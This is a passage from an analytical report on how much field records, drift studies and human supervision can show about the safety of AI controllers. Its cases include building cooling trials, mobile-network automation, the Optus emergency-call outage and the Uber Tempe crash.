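The AI stayed within the 24 limits most of the time, about as consistently as the conventional controller. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the researchers and Trane then revised them. This was reasonable engineering, but a breach early in the test might not have counted as one later. The AI also retrained every day on the latest data, so the record at each site, about 45 days of AI control and roughly 13,000 decisions, covers dozens of versions. The savings were smallest in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment ran near its maximum. Both tests ran in seasons of changing weather rather than through a whole year.

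*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the system may instead have used predictive control, in which a model forecasts the results of each option. This distinction has little bearing on safety, since either kind of controller can act on a wrong prediction. The slow warming of buildings matters more, because it means a poor setting usually makes people uncomfortable long before it endangers anyone. The same record would therefore be much less reassuring for a chemical reactor.

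### Control loops in communications networks

Mobile networks make decisions at very different speeds. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for radio networks, separates control into loops of under 10 milliseconds, 10 milliseconds to a second, and longer than a second. Changes to the network's configuration are slower still:

| Decision | Typical time | How long a mistake lasts |
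|---|---|---|
| Scheduling: which phone gets which share of radio capacity | About a millisecond | Until the next decision, unless the same error repeats |
| Optimisation: move phones to another cell, balance the load, switch off idle equipment | A fraction of a second to minutes | Seconds or minutes |
| Configuration: change software, routes or firewall settings | Minutes to hours | Until someone notices and reverses it |

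An AI scheduler has to work in a closed loop because nobody can approve a scheduling decision in a millisecond. A single scheduling mistake affects a few phones and may delay some data. A configuration mistake can cut off a whole region for hours, but a person has time to check a configuration change before it is made. Operators can therefore give AI the most freedom in scheduling, where each decision matters least.

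TM Forum, an association of telecoms companies, grades this freedom from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself in all conditions. At level 3, the network can adjust itself in some situations within limits people have set. At level 4, it can also predict problems and act on them across several parts of the network. An operator can reach different levels for different tasks, perhaps level 4 for saving energy and level 2 for configuration. The levels describe how much work people have handed over but set no limit on errors, so a level 4 network could still make bad decisions more often than its engineers did.

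### What "five nines" allows

Telecoms engineers usually state reliability requirements as availability, and "five nines" means 99.999%:

| Availability | Downtime allowed in a year |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5.3 minutes |
| 99.9999% | 32 seconds |

A call passes through many pieces of equipment. If it needs five of them, each available 99.999% of the time, and their outages never overlap, calls can fail for about 26 minutes a year. Adding backups helps much more than using better parts. Two machines that are each down for 8.8 hours a year would be down at the same time for only 32 seconds a year if their outages were independent. But if one outage in 20 affects both machines, perhaps because they receive the same faulty update, they would be down together for about 26 minutes a year.

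The same arithmetic shows how rarely an AI that changes a network's configuration can make a bad change. Suppose it makes a change every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year, and a bad change cuts off service for 30 minutes before engineers find and reverse it. To keep downtime within 5.3 minutes a year, no more than one change in 200,000 could be bad. If automatic monitoring reversed each bad change within a minute, the limit would be about one in 6,700, which is 30 times as many bad changes with no improvement to the AI itself.

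To show that an AI meets either limit, an operator that reports fewer dropped calls after a trial would also have to publish how many changes the AI made, how many the AI or the engineers reversed, and how long each bad change lasted.

### The Optus emergency-call outage

People can die when emergency calls fail. On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, stopped many callers in three states and the Northern Territory from reaching Triple Zero, the national emergency number. Engineers, not AI, planned and carried out the upgrade, but an AI with permission to change a network could make the same kind of mistake.

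Optus had asked its contractor, Nokia, to upgrade 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades went well. Before starting on the sixteenth, an engineer isolated it from the network as a precaution but did not redirect its traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), a software engineer's commentary, summarises these events from Kerry Schott's independent review, commissioned by Optus.

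The sixteenth upgrade used an older procedure, from 2022, whereas in the previous six upgrades of this type of firewall engineers had not isolated the equipment. The fifteen earlier successes were therefore not evidence about the sixteenth upgrade. Even if every upgrade had used the same method, fifteen successes would have been weak evidence, because a failure probability of up to 18% per upgrade would remain plausible.

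Schott listed ten mistakes. RNZ (2025) reports that Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions and that Nokia then chose and approved the wrong method. Three Nokia engineers reviewed the procedure without noticing the missing step, and the change was recorded as having "no impact". Two alerts went off during the upgrade, one at each company, but nobody investigated them properly. When engineers then checked whether the upgrade had worked, they missed the rising number of failed calls.

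Schott blamed carelessness and a failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer carried out the chosen procedure correctly, and that the review never explains why Nokia chose it. Replacing the engineers with software might help if they were careless, but if that procedure was wrong, software would have followed it too.

Triple Zero calls on the Optus network failed for about 13 hours after a firewall upgrade, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Stephen Rue, the chief executive of Optus, said the company had measured nothing abnormal after the upgrade but did not specifically monitor whether it was carrying emergency calls. Schott found that Optus tracked emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in particular regions.

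Counting connected calls by region might have revealed the problem much sooner. During the outage, 605 phones tried to reach Triple Zero, or about 43 an hour. If a quarter of them got through, the number of connected calls would have fallen to about 11 an hour. A count of 43 usually varies by six or seven by chance, so a drop of 32 would have stood out within an hour or two, though it might have taken longer at night, when fewer people call.

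Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, did not notice the Optus outage either. Of the 605 phones, 66 connected through another company's network, as phones are supposed to do when their own network fails. Telstra said that 66 extra calls over 14 hours did not show up in its totals, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

An earlier safety fix may have contributed. Optus had cut the time limit for connecting an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10 so that phones could retry sooner, because one model of Google phone could not reconnect after a failed emergency call. Other Australian networks use limits between 150 and 600 seconds, and Schott found no other significant difference between how Optus and those networks handle emergency calls. Optus has since restored the 600-second limit.

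Official accounts of the harm differ. In *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Chisholm, speaking for the government's communications department, said that the outage had blocked more than 600 calls and that people had linked it to three deaths. The Senate inquiry's final report, as summarised in The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*, lists 605 calls as potentially affected, of which 455 apparently never connected. Optus links two deaths to the outage, and coroners are still investigating. In July 2026 the communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000. The 605 figure is a count of phones, so repeated attempts from the same phone may partly explain why ACMA's number is higher.

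A network with 99.999% availability ("five nines") would take about 160 years to accumulate fourteen hours of downtime. Yet the outage would hardly change the average success rate for all calls. If Optus carried, for illustration, ten million calls a day, the 455 failed emergency calls would be about one in eight million of the year's total. A network could therefore meet its overall target even if its most important service failed for most of a day. An AI that learned to maximise the share of successful calls would improve its score very little by protecting emergency calls, unless its designers set a separate limit on emergency call failures.

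The outage also shows a weakness in Lindfors's requirement that AI have a plan for undoing each change. Optus could reverse the upgrade, but only after someone had discovered that calls were failing. An AI would also need to monitor a measurement that reveals such failures.

Planned maintenance also set off a Telstra outage in July 2026, when incorrect date information spread through parts of its mobile network after work on the system that synchronises the network's clocks. CNA's *Telstra CEO says external review finds network timing system caused July outage* reports that Telstra had not treated this system as critical, and that poor visibility of it slowed the search for the cause. Optus had also listed its firewall as low risk. A change to a system that seems minor can affect much of a network, so limiting an AI to "low-risk" equipment protects the network only if that classification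 is correct.

### Why the successes give no failure rate

The Senate inquiry examined eight emergency-call failures between 2018 and July 2026, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands*. It recommended compulsory reliability standards with substantial fines. Inquiries like this can explain individual failures in detail, but neither telecoms companies nor plants have a common register of incidents involving AI control. They also lack an agreed measure of exposure like the miles that Waymo publishes:

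| Record | Exposure published | Main result | Failures and interventions published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | 271.3 million driverless miles | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Individual crashes |
| Distillation column (Yokogawa) | 840 hours, then almost a year | 40% less steam | No counts |
| Google's data centres (Gamble and Gao) | Several sites over nine months | About 30% better cooling efficiency | No counts |
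| Commercial buildings (Luo and colleagues) | Two three-month tests on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy | How often the AI kept within its limits, averaged over one test |

Adding up successful projects does not solve the problem, because companies choose which projects to announce. Suppose 20 plants each test an AI controller for 35 days, and each controller fails about once in 50 days. About ten of the tests will finish without a failure. If only those ten plants publish their results, the public record will show 350 days of operation without a failure. The usual formula would then put the failure rate at no more than one in 117 days, when the true rate is more than twice as high.

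Plants and network operators could fix much of this by publishing data that their control systems can log: the hours under AI control, the number of commands, the number that local checks rejected, and every operator takeover with its reason. They would need to include trials that they abandoned. An independent reviewer could then use the reasons to separate takeovers that responded to real danger from those made only out of caution, which is necessary for calculating a rate of dangerous failures.

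## Studies of how performance changes over time

An operating record describes one version of a system under the conditions of one period. Performance may later get worse because something has changed, or better because engineers have fixed faults. Researchers have measured both, though mostly in forecasting models and traffic classifiers rather than AI controllers.

### How evidence expires

Evidence about an AI system can lose its value in several ways:

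- A sensor wears out, or a technician replaces it with one that reads slightly differently.
- The system meets new conditions, such as a different raw material in a plant or snow in a city where the taxis had driven only in summer.
- The same inputs come to need a different answer. As a catalyst ages, for example, a reactor may need a higher temperature to produce the same output.
- The developer updates the software.
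- An outside supplier changes the model that the system uses over the internet, or withdraws it and leaves the owner to switch to a successor with no record in that plant.

The changes in the list alter the failure rate, so the failures they cause are not random. Random failures occur at some rate even when nothing changes, and longer testing measures that rate more precisely. If a plant has run for 30,000 hours without a failure and a new gauge then makes its AI fail once in 1,000 hours, the earlier hours no longer measure the risk.

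Changes in sensors, conditions and right answers are all forms of drift. Engineers describe them with two probabilities. If x is the input and y the right answer, then

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

*A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) defines covariate drift as a change in P(x) alone, meaning that the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), as with the ageing catalyst. Engineers can detect covariate drift by watching the sensors, but to confirm concept drift they need the right answers, which often come late. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) covers quality prediction in sintering, a process that fuses powdered ore into lumps, and has to allow for quality results that arrive late or never.

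Drift can occur without a fault. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a model of a metal 3D printer that set off a drift alarm although the researchers had not disturbed the process. The nozzle rises as the part grows, and during ordinary printing it had risen above the heights in the model's recent data.

Random variation can also look like drift. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* tested three commercial models on the same X-rays twice, a month apart. ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.8%, with eight answers going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Chance could easily produce that difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers switched between right and wrong on 32 cases. A customer has to run each case several times on both dates to tell whether the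 supplier has changed a model or its answers just vary from run to run.

### The 2022 study of ageing models

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard types of prediction model, including a neural network, on 32 datasets covering flight delays at 15 American airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They trained each model on a year of data ending on a random date, then tested it on data from a later random date. They repeated this 20,000 times and divided each later error by the error at the time of training. In 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, the model got worse with age.

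Some models lost accuracy gradually, but one neural network predicted well for about a year before its errors grew rapidly. A linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In other cases, the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, which an average would not show.

The 91% figure counts the pairs that got worse but doesn't measure how much worse they got. Of the 32 datasets, 26 come from airports or stocks, so those two industries weigh heavily in the result. All the models made numerical forecasts, and none controlled a machine. Vela and colleagues kept only pairs that predicted well at first, so some of the later decline may be due to chance.

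Vela and colleagues also regard ageing as a separate phenomenon that drift may trigger but does not fully explain, because they chose data without abrupt changes. Taken literally, this goes too far, because the expected error of an unchanged model can rise only if its data change. Their results show that the change in the data can be too subtle to see in a chart, and that it affects some models much more than others.

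### Newer studies of networks and plants

Communications networks now provide longer records. In *CESNET-TimeSeries26*, Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2026) published 995 days of traffic data from the Czech academic network, which has about half a million users a day. They trained a simple seasonal model on the first year and did not retrain it for the next 20 months. Its median error rose from 25.5% to 123.9%, on a scale where 0% is perfect and 200% is the worst possible. When the same kind of model was retrained every 30 days, its error stayed near 29.5%. After about 2.3 months, the first model's error was more than 1.5 times the retrained model's.

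Other systems lose accuracy much more slowly. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) examined forecasts of processor and memory use in 16 data series. Accuracy mostly stayed steady, although errors grew gradually on five machines. In *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026), a program that identifies encrypted internet services lost about 10 points of accuracy in three weeks on one dataset but showed no noticeable loss on another from the same operator's network. A retraining interval that suits one system can therefore be far too long or needlessly short for another.

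Performance can also recover by itself. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, trained a classifier to recognise 21 kinds of household device, such as smart speakers and cameras, from their network traffic. Its score was 0.974 out of 1 at the end of 2021 and began to decline in mid-2022, as firmware updates and other changes altered the devices' behaviour. Over two years, recognition declined for 11 kinds of device, held steady for six, and fell and then recovered for the other four. The classifier often failed to recognise one smart-home hub from February to August 2023, then succeeded again without being retrained.

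Azizi and colleagues also built an alarm for unfamiliar traffic. It flagged 77% of the traffic that the classifier misidentified, but even in the first six months it also flagged about 29% of the traffic that the classifier identified correctly. Changed inputs are therefore a poor measure of failures. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes the opposite problem in a mobile operator's model for predicting which customers will leave. The model began raising many more false alarms within months, and the operator's indicators of input drift did not account for the increase.

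Average scores can hide drift in one important category. In *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* (2026), a system's score for telling attacks from normal traffic rose from 0.773 to 0.908 over three successive periods, while its score for recognising reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a network for weaknesses, fell from 0.458 to 0.093.

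Retraining the device classifier every week on all the new traffic removed almost all of the decline, but someone would have had to label about 33,000 records a week. Labelling a smaller random sample worked better than labelling only the traffic the alarm had flagged, because the flagged traffic left out some of the devices' new behaviour. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (Soukup, Plny and colleagues, 2025) says that operators usually retrain completely, often without investigating why performance fell. In a plant this could be dangerous, because a model retrained on a faulty gauge's readings may learn to treat the fault as normal.

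### Reliability growth in the California tests

Failure rates can also fall as engineers find and fix faults, which is called reliability growth. Pan and colleagues looked for it in the two years of California records described earlier, which contain 479 disengagements by cars from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. For each company and month, they modelled the number of disengagements N as

N ~ Poisson(e^(α + βt) × x),

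where x is the distance driven that month, t is the number of the month and α sets the starting rate. Including the distance prevents a company from appearing to get worse merely because it drove more. The slope β shows the trend. A slope of −0.021, Waymo's result, means that disengagements per mile fell by about 2% a month.

The standard error measures how much the slope could vary by chance. For Waymo it was 0.011, so the slope was 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. But a Poisson model requires events to be independent, and the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was 2.03 times what the model predicts. If the events were clustered, the 224 recorded would carry only about as much information as 110 independent ones. Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by √2.03 to correct for this, which raised it to 0.016. The slope is then only 1.3 standard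 errors below zero, and chance could easily explain it.

The adjusted standard errors give these ranges for the monthly change:

| Company | Slope β | Adjusted standard error | Change in disengagements per mile, per month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 0.042 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
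| Zoox | +0.008 | 0.023 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI still improved after the adjustment. Waymo may have improved too, but its possible change over two years ranges from a fall of about 70% to a rise of almost 30%. Waymo also started with the lowest rate, so it had fewer easy faults to fix.

The evidence that Pony AI improved is weaker than the table suggests. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, analysed the same events car by car. In about the first 200 days, all of Pony AI's disengagements came from two cars that each drove around ten miles a day. The high starting rate, and therefore much of the decline, may be due to those two cars rather than the company's software.

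Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of crash risk. In a disengagement, the test driver takes over because the technology has failed or because the driver decides that it would be unsafe to continue. Many takeovers prevent nothing worse than an awkward stop, and a car can crash without one. If drivers come to trust the car and take over half as often, the disengagement rate halves without any change in the software, and the risk of a crash may rise. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) therefore uses growth models only to project disengagements and applies conservative Bayesian inference to rare events such as deaths.

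### How long it takes to notice a change

A growth analysis covers a finished period, whereas sequential monitoring updates the evidence as events happen, so an operator can respond while the system is still running. One common method of sequential monitoring is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which keeps a running score.

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week and normally has a serious crash every 20 weeks. Its operator wants to know if that rate doubles, so it keeps a score that starts at zero and never drops below it. The score rises by 1 with each serious crash and falls steadily by 1 every 14 weeks (20 × ln 2, rounded, which is the best interval for detecting a doubling). At the normal crash rate, the score falls faster than it rises, so it stays near zero. If crashes start to happen every ten weeks, it climbs. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 5.

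If crashes are independent, a false alarm occurs about once every 45 years. But if the rate of serious crashes doubles, the alarm takes an average of 2.7 years to detect it. By then the fleet has had about 14 serious crashes, seven more than normal. Setting the alarm threshold at 4 would shorten the delay by only about eight months and make false alarms more than twice as common.

Operators therefore monitor precursors, which are more frequent events that tend to come before serious ones. If the same fleet brakes hard 100 times a week, the score falls by 1 every 70 minutes, and the operator can set the alarm at a score of 16 and still have a false alarm only about once in 50 years. The alarm then detects a doubling in the rate of hard braking in about two days.

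Tracking hard braking is useful only if it becomes more common when serious crashes do. A car that fails to detect an obstacle may not brake at all. Waymo's school-bus fault led to no known collisions, so an operator could have found it quickly only by counting illegal passes of school buses. In a plant, useful precursors might include commands that a safety monitor rejects and times when pressure comes within a set margin of its limit.

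Clustered events, such as every car braking hard on the day of a snowstorm, also cause extra false alarms, and seasonal patterns can too. Koumar and colleagues accounted for seasonal patterns by comparing each period with the same season in other years. Christmas and summer then differed from expectations by only about 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.0 for a partial failure of the measuring equipment and 5.6 for a change to the network's wireless system. This method needs at least two years of data, and few AI controllers have that much before their next update.

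### What an update does to old evidence

One position is that every update restarts the count, because the new version has not yet operated. This avoids any assumption about how similar the two versions are, but it requires a record of which version was running at each failure, and each version must stay in use long enough to build up its own evidence. To show that they meet a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, ten identical controllers would have to run for about four months between updates. That is impossible for a system that retrains every day, as the AI for cooling commercial buildings did.

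Mobile networks may face the same problem. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) reports that specifications from 3GPP, which sets mobile standards, allow a fall in performance to trigger retraining automatically. Retraining limits the effects of drift, but each retrained model starts with no operating record.

The other position is that engineers can carry over part of the old evidence if they can argue that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of keeping all the old evidence or none of it. Their example is a driverless car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city, with its software unchanged. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which supports the argument that summer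 is no more dangerous.

The assessor then has to put numbers on three beliefs. In the example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 winter situations, 80% confident that the same limit holds in summer, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The claim to be shown is that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer situations. Under conservative Bayesian inference, 1,000 failure-free winter situations support this claim as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. If 200 failure-free summer situations are already on record, adding the 1,000 winter situations raises confidence in the claim from 84% to 90%.

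Additional winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. The same would apply to a software update. If an assessor is 90% sure that an update did no harm, but cannot rule out that any harm was serious, confidence above 90% in the new version requires evidence about that version, however much the old one has been driven.

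Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, and the 90% is harder to justify for updates. Weather and traffic records allow a comparison of seasons, but no such record shows how a retrained network will behave. Engineers can rerun every past failure and replay recorded driving through both versions, then examine each case in which the outputs differ, but this supports the comparison only for situations in the recordings. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* also mentions methods that combine the old record with confidence that the software has no faults. Such confidence is plausible for a short program that engineers have verified, but hardly for a large neural network.

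A new version can be no worse overall and still introduce a danger in one situation, such as Waymo's school-bus fault. Engineers need to compare the versions separately in each dangerous situation, and they can reuse the old evidence only for situations where the new version is no worse.

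## Human supervisors as the last safeguard: experiments and accident reports

When tests and operating records cannot rule out a dangerous error, companies often rely on a person to catch it, arguing that an imperfect AI is acceptable as long as someone can overrule it. To prevent harm, that person has to notice the error, understand it and act before the process safety time runs out. Suppose a supervisor notices 90% of dangerous errors, understands 90% of those and responds in time to 90% of the ones understood. The supervisor then prevents harm from only 73% of the errors. A controller that makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours would still cause harm about every 3,700 hours.

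An attentive supervisor can still make mistakes. The remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus was not loading had looked at the scene and responded to the car's prompt.

### How long drivers take to respond

Most of the controlled evidence on response times comes from research on cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, people sat in a simulator, often with something to read or watch, while the car drove itself. The car then signalled them to take over, or a hazard appeared, and researchers timed how long the participants took to steer, brake or press a button. Only five of the studies used a real car.

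The studies reported 520 average times, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 108 km/h travels 82 metres in that time. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from a study in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

To isolate the effect of each condition, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

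| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Audible request instead of a visual one (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

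Drivers improve after a single earlier takeover, which suggests that experiments may underestimate response times in ordinary use. Participants also know that something will probably happen, while a driver whose car has needed no help for months has no recent practice and no reason to expect trouble.

An average response time also doesn't show how slow the slowest people are. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are usually skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment it cites, young drivers talking on the phone in heavy traffic took an average of 3.66 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. If those times followed a log-normal distribution, about one driver in 20 would need more than six seconds and about one in 60 more than seven. Some earlier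 reviewers had treated seven seconds as the minimum for a fully distracted driver, while others preferred ten.

Giving all drivers much more time would not fully solve the problem, because they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin, but acknowledge that this needs more research. It would protect slow drivers only if the car could identify them in advance.

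Real takeovers can be faster than simulated ones. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' cars. Those drivers were probably test drivers watching the road, so the average is weak evidence of how quickly a commuter watching a film would take over.

All these times end when the driver first responds, which may be well before the car is safe. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that the 2019 analysis did not measure how well people took over. They add that individual times could have been much longer than the averages, and that collisions are the outliers.

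### Monitoring without an alarm

In 486 of the 520 conditions in the 2019 analysis, the car signalled the driver to take over. An AI that does not detect its own wrong decision sends no such signal, so the supervisor has to find the error unaided. Basing the signal on a model's stated confidence would not solve this, since some models report almost the same confidence when they fail as when they succeed.

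People are bad at monitoring automated systems when errors are rare. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy down readings without taking them in.

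A working controller can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a tank starts to leak and the AI opens the inlet valve further to keep the level steady. An operator watching the level sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open, by which time the leak may be too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor their own controls for unusual movements and to fail obviously.

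Computers also make decisions too fast for a person to check each one. Nobody can check ten steering decisions a second, so a supervisor can only judge whether the car's overall behaviour seems acceptable. If a company installed the computer because its decisions are better than a person's, the supervisor may not know which ones to reject.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants. Her central argument is that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then waits for the situations the designers found too difficult to automate, while the computer does the routine work that used to keep the operator in practice.

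Experienced plant operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, whereas beginners tend to overshoot and correct repeatedly. Without practice, an experienced operator starts to perform like a beginner. But when an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the task requires more skill than normal operation.

The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer does not have that preparation.

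She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

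The distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, could face this problem because its fallback is manual control. Future operators who have only watched the AI will not know how to adjust the valves by hand unless the plant gives them practice. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her time already depended on the skills of former manual operators.

In her paper, she argues from earlier studies and does not measure how quickly skills fade. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields to identify where the problems she described persist.

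### Why better automation can weaken supervision

If an AI makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, an operator who works 1,800 hours a year will see one about every five and a half years. Long periods without errors give the operator little practice and good reason to trust the system.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) summarises research on this effect, known as automation complacency. Researchers have found it in air traffic control and in simulated industrial monitoring where people watched several systems. Work published in 1982 found that people are less likely to detect a failure when a system rarely fails.

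An invented example shows how this can cancel the benefit of a better AI:

| Time between the AI's dangerous errors | Share the supervisor misses | Time between harmful errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 5% | 2,000 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 60% | 1,700 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 95% | 10,500 hours |

Complacency is most dangerous when an AI is good enough for people to trust but not to run alone. The AI in the middle row makes a tenth as many errors as the one in the first row but causes slightly more harm. The AI in the last row is safer, even though its supervisor catches almost no errors. If supervisors originally miss 5% of errors, an AI that makes fewer than a twentieth as many must cause less harm, even if its supervisor misses every one.

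The size of the effect depends on the task, and the NTSB notes that people become less complacent in simple ones. Some operators trust automation too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching to manual control. She also cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision and checking the computer added to their work. Operators who only receive advice from an AI may therefore be overloaded rather than complacent.

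Planting artificial errors would keep supervisors alert, but Bainbridge thought making the real system fail more often would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with one operator on board. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian:

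| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
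| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object and could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators said they encountered them routinely.

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms and give the operator time to take over. But it did not alert the operator when that second began. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if hard braking could prevent the collision altogether. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually with 0.2 seconds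 left, less than a third of the shortest average takeover time in the 2019 analysis.

The operator therefore had to notice the woman without help. For 34% of the time the car was moving, the operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked only afterwards.

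The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of the car leaving a bend would have stopped it in time. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers responsible for watching the road took an average of 2.14 seconds to respond, though the manufacturers' drivers averaged 1.14. The NTSB reasonably concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity, but the margin was small.

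The agency called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. The show on her phone had started a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so any complacency must have built up before this drive, perhaps over the 73 times she had completed the route. Other operators used their phones too. Uber's occasional checks of cabin video had found 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

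Uber had also removed several protections that did not depend on her attention, or that would have supported it. It changed them after the crash:

| Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off during automated driving | Volvo's system stays on |
| One operator per car, down from two the previous autumn | Two operators |
| Supervisors rarely reviewed cabin video | A camera alerts the operator and a supervisor after several seconds of looking away |
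| No safety department or formal safety plan | An independent safety department |
| Software held back emergency braking for a second | Software brakes at once |

Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking because its own radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After a new tablet made note-taking easier, Uber also removed the second operator from each car, which let it run more cars. Together, these decisions left one person as the main protection against a software fault.

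In Volvo's simulations, its own system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by a British research organisation, the system also either avoided a dummy or greatly slowed the car.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture led to several contributing factors. Uber's decisions matter more for preventing another crash, because a replacement operator would have had the same task.

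### Driver monitoring in cars on sale

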